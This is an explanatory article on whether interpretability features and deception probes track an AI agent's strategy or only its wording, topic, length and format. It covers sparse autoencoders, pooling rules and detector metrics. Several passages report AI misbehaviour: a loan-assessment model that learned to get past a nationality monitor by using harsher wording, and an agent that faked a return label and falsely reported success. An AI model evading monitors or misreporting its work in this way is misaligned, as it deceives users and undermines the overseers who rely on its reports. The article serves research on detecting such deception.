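# Testing whether sequence-level interpretability features track an agent's strategy or only its wording and topic

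## What a sequence-level feature is and why its meaning is in doubt

A sequence-level feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that takes one value for a whole stretch of text, such as a passage, a turn in a conversation or an agent's complete attempt at a task. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these models, extract such features in large numbers and give them names like "backtracking" or "deception". Each name is a guess about what the feature means, and *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that show how the guess can be wrong. The first, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", expresses backtracking, the abandoning of one approach for another, without using the word "wait". The second is "Please wait by the entrance". A feature that responds to the word "wait" would miss the first sentence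 and activate on the second, which involves no backtracking.

On ordinary data, the same feature would seem to track reasoning. Models that reason step by step tend to write "wait" when they are about to change course, and most other text uses the word far less. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a "wait" detector can therefore separate reasoning from other text very well. They add that amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, which can pass for reflection. Many of the supposed reasoning features they tested responded to a few inserted words.

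### Activations, features and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer of the network updates this vector. The vector is called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a channel that all components share, where each one reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result back. The vector after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus all updates so far.

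Some of those updates come from attention heads, which also read the vectors at earlier tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) argues that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. So the vector at the token "wait" can hold much more than the word itself, perhaps including the plan the model is about to drop. A feature that fires at only one word could therefore still track a strategy.

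A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. In the notation of Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, it turns an activation vector x into a code f and then back into an approximation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. Training makes x̂ resemble x while keeping the number of nonzero entries small. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. Wang and colleagues expand vectors of 4,096 numbers into codes of 65,536 entries, of which about 128 are nonzero for an average input. The training objective has no term for strategy. Bhalla and colleagues complain that ordinary SAEs often learn trivial features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence.

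A feature gets its name only after training. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) had the language model Claude describe each feature from the 25 examples that activated it most. If all 25 contain the word "wait" and all 25 show backtracking, neither a person nor a model can tell from them whether the feature tracks the word or the backtracking.

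A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations and named after the labels. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to detect three kinds of misleading report by AI agents working in simulated everyday apps such as email and shopping. An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, a trajectory is the episode's record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, and a span is any contiguous run of tokens within a trajectory. The trajectories in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of the agents' own. A detector built this way can only pick up what a reader of the transcript could, so anyone judging a feature should ask which model's activations it comes from.

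Pooling combines many per-token values into one value for a span. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents playing the board game Diplomacy, pools each SAE feature over a trajectory in four ways: whether it fired at all, its maximum, its mean and its sum. The choice of method can change which feature ranks higher. Suppose one feature has the values 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 over five tokens and another has 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. The maximum ranks the single spike higher (6 against 2), while the mean (1.2 against 2) and the sum (6 against 10) rank the steady signal higher. Turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs pool earlier, averaging the model's activations before encoding them.

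Steering means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, or removing it, while the model runs. Ma and colleagues use x′ = x + γ f_max w, where w is the feature's direction, f_max its highest activation on reasoning text and γ the chosen strength. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) injects what it calls "strategy-specific features" this way to control how a model reasons. Researchers still need a good way to measure the effect. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a direction taken from a base model made the reasoning-trained version backtrack. Projecting the direction onto the vocabulary did not produce backtracking keywords, which suggests that it represents something more abstract than a word. But the paper used a "Wait" metric to compare it with other directions.

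### Three measures of how well a detector does

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three deceptive episodes score 9, 7 and 4, and two honest ones score 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a deceptive episode with an honest one, and the deceptive episode scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

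Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures the share of deceptive episodes a monitor would catch in use. With 1,000 honest episodes and 50 deceptive ones, a 1% false-alarm rate means setting the threshold so that 10 honest episodes exceed it. If 20 deceptive episodes also exceed it, recall is 40%.

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a feature averages 3.0 on reasoning text and 2.0 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.25, then d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even a large effect can leave substantial overlap between the groups. For two bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.71.

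A detector can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for false claims that had an AUROC of 0.979 on real trajectories, but it caught only 18.9% of the 37 positive ones at a 1% false-alarm rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. They set the false-alarm rate per turn, not per episode. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn episodes.

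### What "strategy" can mean for an agent

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that specifies a move for every situation that might arise. A trajectory contains only the moves an agent made in the situations it encountered. Two agents can therefore produce identical trajectories while following different strategies, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. For testing, a strategy is the course of action an agent has settled on, and each test has to define it by what the agent does when something changes.

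Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use this idea to separate strategic deception from reflex. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at a sceptical owner, that is some evidence for the reflex. They raise the same doubt about a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or it may only have learned to use harsher wording for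 some nationalities. Smith and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but say that only further investigation could settle it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper criterion. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

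The criterion also applies to software. Suppose an agent deletes a log file, which frees disk space and also hides an error. If the space would become free even with the file in place, an agent that only wanted space can leave the file alone, but one that wanted to hide the error will still delete it. Ward and colleagues note that agents often act for several reasons at once, so guaranteeing one outcome may not change the behaviour even when that outcome was one of the reasons.

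Much of the literature uses weaker definitions. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts a solution to a competition mathematics problem as backtracking if it contains any of thirteen phrases, among them "Wait", "Hmm" and "On second thought"; 1,584 of 4,550 solutions qualified. This label is easy to compute and often sensible, but a plain search for those phrases would score a perfect AUROC against it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise uses the probability of a backtracking token as a proxy for how committed a model is to a proposed answer.

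Backtracking can be defined without reference to wording. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal steps instead of written ones. It counts a run as backtracking when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, a different answer later leads for at least three, and the model finishes on the later one. By this definition, 32% of the base variant's runs backtracked.

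Deception labels are mostly behavioural too. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports signals that precede an agent's deceptive acts, but cautions that they predict behaviour and are not direct evidence of intent. In some cases the label could not come from the transcript. *Telling FIBS* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers identically in ten out of ten neutral runs, then uses a hint to push it to another answer, and drops replies that mention the answer key. The remaining replies are wrong, and nothing in their text shows that the model had another answer. Cases like this are the main reason to want a detector that reads activations.

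### Six things a feature may be following instead

A surface correlate is anything other than the strategy that goes along with it in the data. Six of them need testing.

- Words: "wait" for backtracking, or the vocabulary of lies and secrets for deception.
- Topic. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that deception probes may respond to high-stakes vocabulary or villainous characters. Among the SAE features that Der and colleagues found are ones for car repair and neuroscience.
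- Format, such as numbered steps, code or tool output. Der and colleagues also found a feature for outlines with Roman numerals.
- Length. A model that changes course usually writes more, and a longer span gives a maximum or a sum more chances to rise. The link is not universal: Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between an episode's length and deception.
- The instruction received. Researchers often obtain deception by asking for it or by setting up a role-play, so a feature may register the request. Gupta and colleagues ran existing deception probes on sarcasm, on recited lines and on characters such as a medieval peasant, none of it meant to deceive, and the probes often raised false alarms.
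- The outcome. In one AgentDecept task an agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a fake label, sent it under the original filename and reported success, and it got the higher task-completion score. A feature for "the task went well" would have misread both.

### Why ordinary episodes cannot settle the question

In ordinary data these things occur together, so a detector of any one of them scores well as a detector of the strategy. Some invented numbers show how well. Take 200 passages, half of which backtrack:

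| | Contains "wait" | No "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 90 | 10 |
| No backtracking | 5 | 95 |

A detector that only looks for the word "wait" catches 90% of the backtracking with 5% false alarms, an AUROC of about 0.93. A feature that tracks backtracking itself, but noisily, might catch 85% with 10% false alarms and score 0.88. Anyone choosing by AUROC would pick the word detector. Collecting ten times as many passages of the same kind would make both scores more precise without changing their order. Only 15 of the 200 passages contain evidence that could separate the two explanations, and the overall score almost completely obscures it.

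With agents, the informative cases may not exist. If every deceptive episode in a collection began with an instruction to deceive, no analysis of that collection can separate deceiving from having received the instruction. Even a varied collection quickly becomes too small to cover every combination as the number of correlates grows. Six correlates, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and Zhang and colleagues had 37 positive trajectories for their best probe.

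SAEs may add their own bias. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a reasoning activation has two parts: a fixed cue that always points in one direction, and the varied ways of carrying out the reasoning, which spread over many directions. A penalty on active entries subtracts a fixed amount from each one. The cue is concentrated in a single entry, so it loses little, while the varied part is split into many small entries that the penalty mostly removes. If both parts have size 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the cue keeps 0.75 of its size under their formulas. If the varied part spreads over 100 directions, it keeps at most about 1.4% of its energy. Real SAE training is more complicated, and Ma and colleagues offer the result as a reason for testing, not as proof about any particular feature. They also don't treat wording and reasoning as opposites, since wording is part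 of how reasoning is expressed. A cue feature can still be useful for monitoring, but only as long as the cue and the strategy occur together.

The tests therefore run roughly from least to most effort. The first checks how the feature was pooled. The second turns the feature's name into a prediction that could fail, and the third checks whether a baseline that reads only the text or simple metadata does just as well. The next tests use cue-only texts, which keep the words but lack the strategy, and cue-free texts, which do the reverse. After those come matched pairs that change the strategy while keeping the wording fixed, and cases that separate an instruction from a decision. Steering then tests whether the feature affects what the agent does. The last test uses unseen episodes where the truth is known, including some from model organisms, which are models researchers have deliberately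 trained to have a property such as a hidden goal.

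## How averaging over a span decides which surface cues survive

The choice of pooling rule strengthens some surface correlates and weakens others. Suppose an agent writes a turn of 200 tokens. The topic registers with strength 1 on every token. A decision to change course registers with strength 8 on five tokens, and a stray "wait" that has nothing to do with the decision registers with strength 8 on one. With these invented numbers, the common pooling rules give:

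| | Topic | Decision | Stray "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Maximum | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The topic signal is five times as strong as the decision signal when each is averaged over the span. Taking the maximum instead makes the decision signal eight times as strong as the topic signal, but only equal to the stray word's signal. The sum is the mean multiplied by 200, so it ranks the three signals in the same order as the mean.

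The example assumes that the decision shows up on only five tokens. It may also show up on later tokens, because attention heads move information forward from earlier positions. If it appeared with strength 1 on 100 more tokens, its mean would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. Plotting the feature token by token shows whether the decision is confined to the five tokens or continues past them.

### Pooling the codes of an ordinary SAE

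The simplest construction takes an SAE trained on single tokens, encodes every token, and pools the results. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) does this for transcripts of company earnings calls, up to 20,000 tokens long, by adding up the codes:

s = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_T)

Summed over a full transcript, a feature with a background value of only 0.01 reaches 200. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) keeps more information separate by computing the mean and maximum of each feature, once for the prompt and once for the solution, and joining the four results. Separating the prompt also makes sense for agents, since otherwise a single number would combine an instruction with the response to it. The paper then appends 26 simple measurements, including text length and the share of digits. That is reasonable for sorting training data, which is the paper's purpose, but a classifier built on the combined list could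 rely on length alone.

Another option is to use only the last token, the one position that can attend to the whole sequence. *Follow the Features* (2026) compared this with the mean for choosing training examples and found that the last token did better by half a percentage point. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores company texts on environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the other two. No rule is best for every task, and choosing one by its score on ordinary episodes may favour the rule that best preserves a surface cue that correlates with strategy.

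Features averaged over a response can still correlate with its length. Bhalla and colleagues averaged features over each response in a dataset where human raters had chosen one of two chatbot responses and rejected the other. Features labelled "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language" were more active in the rejected responses. Those responses were also longer, averaging 49.2 tokens against 37.8 for the chosen ones, and these features followed the difference in length more closely than features for topics such as crime did. The correlation remains after averaging because longer responses contain different kinds of writing.

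### Averaging before encoding

A turn-averaged SAE reverses the order. Der and colleagues average the activations over the |T| tokens of a turn and train the SAE to rebuild the result:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ x_t  and  L = ‖x̄ − x̂(x̄)‖²

The dictionary was trained on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over about 1.58 million assistant turns from real chatbot conversations. It has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active for an average turn.

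Any token's activation is the turn's mean plus a remainder, x_t = x̄ + (x_t − x̄). The remainders cancel out over the turn, so the SAE receives no information about them. Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes in a signal through and blocks fast ones. A word that occurs once barely changes the mean, and the order of events within the turn has no direct effect on it. Topic, format, language and register (how formal or colloquial the text is) survive because they are present throughout, as does a word the agent repeats in every sentence. The effects of a system instruction can also survive if they are present throughout the response.

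Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary documents. Their Mean-Chunk SAE averages a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and reconstructs that average. They built it partly to separate the effect of a longer span from the effect of a different training target. They acknowledge that pooling preserves surface details along with meaning.

The order of averaging and encoding matters because an SAE sets weak entries to zero. Suppose a feature direction has readings of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 over five tokens, and the encoder sets anything below 2 to zero. Encoding first keeps the 6, and the mean of the codes is 1.2. Averaging first gives 1.2, which the encoder then sets to zero. A turn-averaged SAE has only about 128 active features per turn, so it may drop a brief decision, whose signal is weakened by averaging, and keep properties that are steady throughout the turn.

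Some evidence from classifiers suggests that the order of pooling and transforming activations has large effects. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained small networks to detect false answers from a model's activations. When the networks pooled the raw activations first, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings. When they transformed each token's activations before pooling, the maximum did better in all twelve. In one setting, the maximum's AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's barely changed. These are supervised classifiers, not SAEs, but the result is what one would expect if the useful signal is concentrated in a few tokens.

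*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a larger loss in models that control robots. The experiment replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction while the robot carried out its tasks. In the component that produces the actions, success averaged 93.8% for the unmodified model, 83.6% with per-token SAEs, and 8.9% with mean-pooled SAEs. This does not prove that the average contained no plan, because copying one averaged vector to every position is a much harsher test than reading a feature from the average. In the late layers of the vision-language component, success stayed between 60% and 85% even with averaging. The paper attributes this to those layers representing the goal and the scene in a way that hardly varies by position. Averaging can therefore preserve a goal that stays steady across positions while losing information that the next action depends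 on.

A per-token SAE works badly on averaged activations. Der and colleagues measured squared error relative to the squared size of the activations. On averages, the error was 0.355 for the per-token SAE and 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. Their nested SAE is a compromise in which half of the features must rebuild the turn's average on their own and the full set must rebuild each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the specialised SAE in each case.

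Reconstruction error also varies with the kind of turn. SAEs trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns. An agent's trajectory includes tool results, which the agent did not write, so it is worth measuring the error on those before interpreting features there.

The features themselves provide mixed evidence. When asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, an assistant answered 95. One turn-averaged feature that activated was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token features were for numbers and digits, not the error. The turn-averaged feature seems to track the error as well as the topic, but it may track only the puzzle, because the examples Der and colleagues show for it are wrong answers to nearly identical puzzles. If the assistant nearly always fails such puzzles, a feature for the puzzle alone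 would activate on the same examples. Testing whether the feature also activates on correct answers to these puzzles would show which it tracks.

Der and colleagues also looked for features associated with particular traits. They instructed the model to show or avoid a trait, then ranked features by the ratio of their activity in the two sets of responses. For hallucination, the top turn-averaged feature was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which seems closer to the opposite of hallucination. Three of the next nine concerned chemistry. The top per-token feature was about prepositions and conjunctions in fabricated stories. Averaging had changed what the features correlated with, from function words to topics and types of response.

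### Using neighbouring text as a guide

Temporal SAEs encode every token separately but train some features to stay steady. Bhalla and colleagues assume that what a speaker means changes slowly while grammar and word choice change quickly. They reserve 20% of the features for the slow part, and these must reconstruct the activation as well as they can, with the other 80% filling in what is missing. Write z_i for the slow features' values at the current token of sequence i, z′_i for their values at the token before, and s for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a batch of N sequences, the additional loss is the average over i of

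−log [ exp s(z_i, z′_i) / Σ_j exp s(z_i, z′_j) ]

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. It is low when a token's slow features resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of the other predecessors in the batch. With two sequences, similarities of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other give a loss of about 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is about 0.69.

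The other tokens in the batch come from other sequences, so topic is often an easy way to tell them apart. Document, language and format may help as well. Information that changes from word to word moves out of the slow features, but the remaining 80% of the dictionary can still represent it. The loss discourages features that differ sharply between adjacent tokens, such as one that fires only when an agent abandons an approach. A feature that stays active for as long as the new plan lasts would fit the loss much better.

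Bhalla and colleagues report that Temporal SAEs recover "semantic" information better than standard SAEs. In the main experiment, a token's semantic label is the subject category of the exam question it came from, such as European history or professional medicine, so the result is about topic. They also paired each token with a random token up to about 25 positions earlier. A classifier using the resulting features got 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from, 10 points worse at grammar, and 2 points worse at subject. Encouraging features to stay steady over a longer span mostly produced features that identify the particular text.

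Steady activation is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks meaning. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the slow features are smooth because the loss encourages smoothness. That paper's own SAEs sum each feature's activity over time, and their slow features are smooth only after this summing. Before it, they jump more from token to token than ordinary features do. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), adds that a repeated word can also be stable over time. It recommends independently varying continuity of meaning, repetition of words and the amount of new information. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts end to end, some features kept firing after the subject had changed, perhaps because the model still held the earlier context. A feature that stays on after an agent changes strategy may also reflect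 earlier context.

Wang and colleagues' Cross-Chunk SAE uses neighbouring text more directly. It takes two adjacent passages, A and B, from the same document and runs the model on each separately, so that neither can attend to the other. It then predicts the average activation of one passage, μ_A or μ_B, from that of the other. Leaving out a scaling factor and a term that revives unused features, the loss is

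L = ½ [ ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖² ]

Wording found only in A does not help predict B, so this objective gives little reward for encoding it. A shared subject does help, and the objective rewards encoding it directly. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, each SAE had to pick out, from 749 candidates of equal length, the passage that came from the same document as a query but shared very few words with it. The Cross-Chunk SAE ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Shared topic is the obvious remaining explanation, since the low overlap makes shared wording unlikely and the equal lengths rule out length.

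Neighbouring turns of an agent share even more than neighbouring passages of a document. They usually have the same task, tools, output format, system instruction and strategy, all of which help predict one turn from another. If the agent changes strategy between the two turns, the old strategy becomes less useful for prediction, while the task and tools remain as useful as before. A variant called Joint-Chunk both reconstructs the passage and predicts its neighbour, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the main experiments. The reconstruction brings back some passage-specific detail, including any surface detail that survives averaging.

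### Removing what the context already contains

Topic is a natural thing to remove from a reasoning step, because the steps before it have already established it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, give both halves of the SAE access to those earlier steps. Write C for the problem and the steps so far, and s for the new step. The encoder reads both, takes the final hidden state and turns it into a sparse code ĥ. The decoder reads C and ĥ, and has to write out s token by token. The loss is

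L = −(1/L_s) Σ log P(t_i | C, ĥ, t_1 … t_(i−1)) + λ‖ĥ‖₁

where L_s is the number of tokens in the step. The last term penalises large codes, so ĥ should contain only what the decoder cannot get from C. If the step reuses a number from the problem, for instance, the code only has to indicate which one.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the code leaves out the topic and other background by encoding a step in its original context and decoding it in an unrelated one. Language-model judges rated how independent the new text was of the original background, from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.91 to 4.99, which suggests that the code does leave this information out.

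The step's own wording survives in the code because the decoder has to reproduce the exact tokens, so the code must contain whatever the context leaves open, including phrasing and length. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on the code of the SAE based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using grade-school mathematics problems. They predicted a step's length with an error of 2.1 tokens, compared with 28.0 for always guessing the average. Perplexity for the first token, roughly the number of equally likely candidates left, was 4.1 instead of 61.0. Predicting whether the step was correct was much harder, with an accuracy of 78.6% compared with 70.5% for always giving the more common answer.

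The first-token result is a reason for caution when studying backtracking, because a code that nearly determines the first token can easily contain a feature for an opening "Wait". In case studies by Yang and colleagues, swapping the entries unique to each of two steps changed the order of operations, while altering shared entries changed mainly the phrasing. These results are encouraging, but they come from individual cases.

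The features also come from a separate model that reads the text. The encoder and decoder are language models that start from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B and are then trained to compress steps, so the code for a step reflects how this encoder represents the step.

### What the comparisons between SAEs measured

Der and colleagues compared their SAEs in two main ways, with opposite results. One was a matching test on 2,000 held-out turns. A judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, read descriptions of the features active in one turn and tried to pick which of ten texts they came from. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

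| Features | Right turn picked out of ten |
|---|---|
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% |

Taking the maximum scores highest because it brings out rare words, which identify a text. This also makes it the method most sensitive to single-word cues. Averaging over a turn scores 73.9%, so broad properties are often enough to tell ten random turns apart, which is unsurprising when the turns cover different topics.

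For the coverage test, Claude first summarised each turn in 24 fields. The judge then saw the summary with two lists of feature descriptions and chose the list that described the turn more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of their comparisons on average, and 79.7% of those against the per-token maximum. Der and colleagues found that the result depended on how they ran the judge. When they supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to enforce a format, the average win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. Other set-ups gave between 62.7% and 83.1%. Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a text-similarity measure that needs no judge, but by a small margin, with 0.663 against 0.617 for the per-token maximum.

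The 24 fields include subject, type of text, language, structure, tone and the role the assistant is playing. A feature list can do well by describing these, so most of the test rewards what a strategy test has to rule out. Two of the fields, "intent" and "rhetorical strategy", sound closer to an agent's strategy, but Claude infers both from the text. In the example that Der and colleagues give, the intent is to inform the reader about two everyday items and the strategy is a point-by-point comparison. If one agent reports a successful upload and believes it, and another gives the same report knowing that the upload failed, their summaries would be the same and the matching test could not distinguish their texts.

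To measure how common high-level features are, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random features from each SAE. For each feature, they showed a language-model judge ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The judge did not know which SAE a feature came from. A feature passed if at least six of the ten passages shared a coherent concept and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% in a standard per-token SAE. In the Temporal SAE, 16.8% passed, so training features to be smooth did not make high-level ones more common by this measure.

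This test is stricter about words than the other two. Its list of surface rules covers exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, markup and punctuation, but not topic, so a feature for cookery would pass. A word-based feature might also pass. The judge is instructed to class a feature as a surface one only if a surface rule explains at least eight of the ten passages. If seven passages contain "wait" and all ten show backtracking, the word falls short of that threshold, while the concept of backtracking fits every passage. A pass shows that the strongest examples share a theme, but not that the feature stays inactive when the theme is present and the strategy is absent.

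All three measures use ordinary text, so none of them can separate strategy from topic or format. Wang and colleagues try to separate reasoning from its wording by rewriting passages. Both groups also intervene on the model in other experiments.

Pooling can distort those tests as well. When Wang and colleagues tested features for reasoning, they scored each document by the feature's highest value on any token or chunk. A per-token SAE therefore had hundreds of chances to exceed its threshold, while a chunk-level SAE had only a few. They later pooled the per-token codes within 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds to allow at most 5% false alarms on ordinary text. For the same feature on the original backtracking passages, the standard per-token SAE's recall fell by 31 percentage points. A reported recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the span, the pooling rule and how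 the threshold was set.

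## Turning a feature's description into a claim that can fail

A language model usually writes a feature's description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a procedure that several later studies follow. They run the model being studied over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each SAE feature fires. For each feature, they show a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask it to describe the pattern. This costs about $200 per million features, which is cheap enough to label a whole dictionary.

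One feature fired in passages containing "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The second model described it as firing on words for directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. Someone looking for a backtracking feature might pick this one, although it may respond only to these words.

To score a description, a language model reads it and predicts where the feature fires in other passages. In the detection test, the model decides whether each passage activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A description that identifies the right words but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. Neither test can distinguish "uses of the word 'wait'" from "changes of approach" if both descriptions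 fit the same passages.

Descriptions based on the examples with the strongest activations were concise but missed many weaker activations, while those based on examples from the whole range of activations could be too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues left features that are active over longer contexts to future work. That is a serious gap for sequence-level features, since 32 tokens may be a small part of an agent's turn.

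### What a high description score leaves open

Features from an untrained network can get good description scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. The random models' features tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, which makes them easy to describe. They also did not fire on more distinct tokens in later layers, as the trained models' features did. Measuring how widely a feature's activations spread across tokens is therefore a simple first check on any feature named for something abstract.

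In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE, either freezing them at random values or holding them close to their starting values. Feature descriptions for these SAEs scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. These are averages over many features, so they do not show that any particular description is wrong, but they do mean that a score of 0.9 is weak evidence that a description is right.

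Examples of texts that activate a feature also don't show which texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to a feature's examples and counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for further real examples, so bad imitations do not explain the failures. The 82 features were only about 6% of those tested, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing on shortened text. These exclusions removed nearly four fifths of the initial sample and may have favoured simple features.

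Writing new text from the description is a harsher test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature publicly labeled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it was specific to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but was for the word "Hates" in film titles.

A description can also depend on the dataset its examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the texts that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, suggested song titles in one dataset but were unrelated to song titles in another. The same can happen with an agent feature described from a single benchmark, because all the examples share that benchmark's tasks and tools.

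*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter version of the description test. It uses one set of articles to write the descriptions and another to test them, and two language models each test the other's descriptions. Some of the negative examples are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. These are more informative than random passages, because almost any description that gets the subject roughly right could rule out random passages. For a strategy feature, the most useful negatives would be cue-only texts, which contain the wording or topic associated with the strategy but not the strategy itself.

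### From features to hypotheses in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy suits a search for strategy features because players negotiate by message, then move their armies and fleets at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues look for changes in an agent's play during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The study covers 900 trajectories from a training run that kept improving and 900 from one that stalled. They had the language model Gemma 3 27B read the transcripts and encoded its activations with an SAE of about 262,000 features. The features therefore show how Gemma represents the game as a reader.

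Each feature was pooled over each trajectory. For each one that rose or fell during training, a language model then wrote a description in three parts: the literal tokens, the contexts in which they appeared, and what the feature revealed about the agent's behaviour. In the third part, the model infers strategy from wording with no test in between. In one example from the prompt, the tokens are "our", "my" and "your", the context is alliance-building, and the insight is "Agent uses possessives for partnership framing".

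The model also rated how interesting each feature was, from 1 to 5. Yan and colleagues normally kept features rated 3 or higher and had a language model group them into themes called Meta-Features. Each theme became a hypothesis about training. For example, "Spheres of Sovereignty" is the hypothesis that agents increasingly use possessive language to claim territory. For comparison, a language model also generated hypotheses from summaries of the games, without using an SAE.

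In the automated check, three language models guessed which of two 250-token excerpts came from early in training and which from late, both with and without a hypothesis to guide them. The hypothesis significantly improved accuracy for 90% of Meta-Features, 45% of single SAE features and 21% of the summary-based hypotheses.

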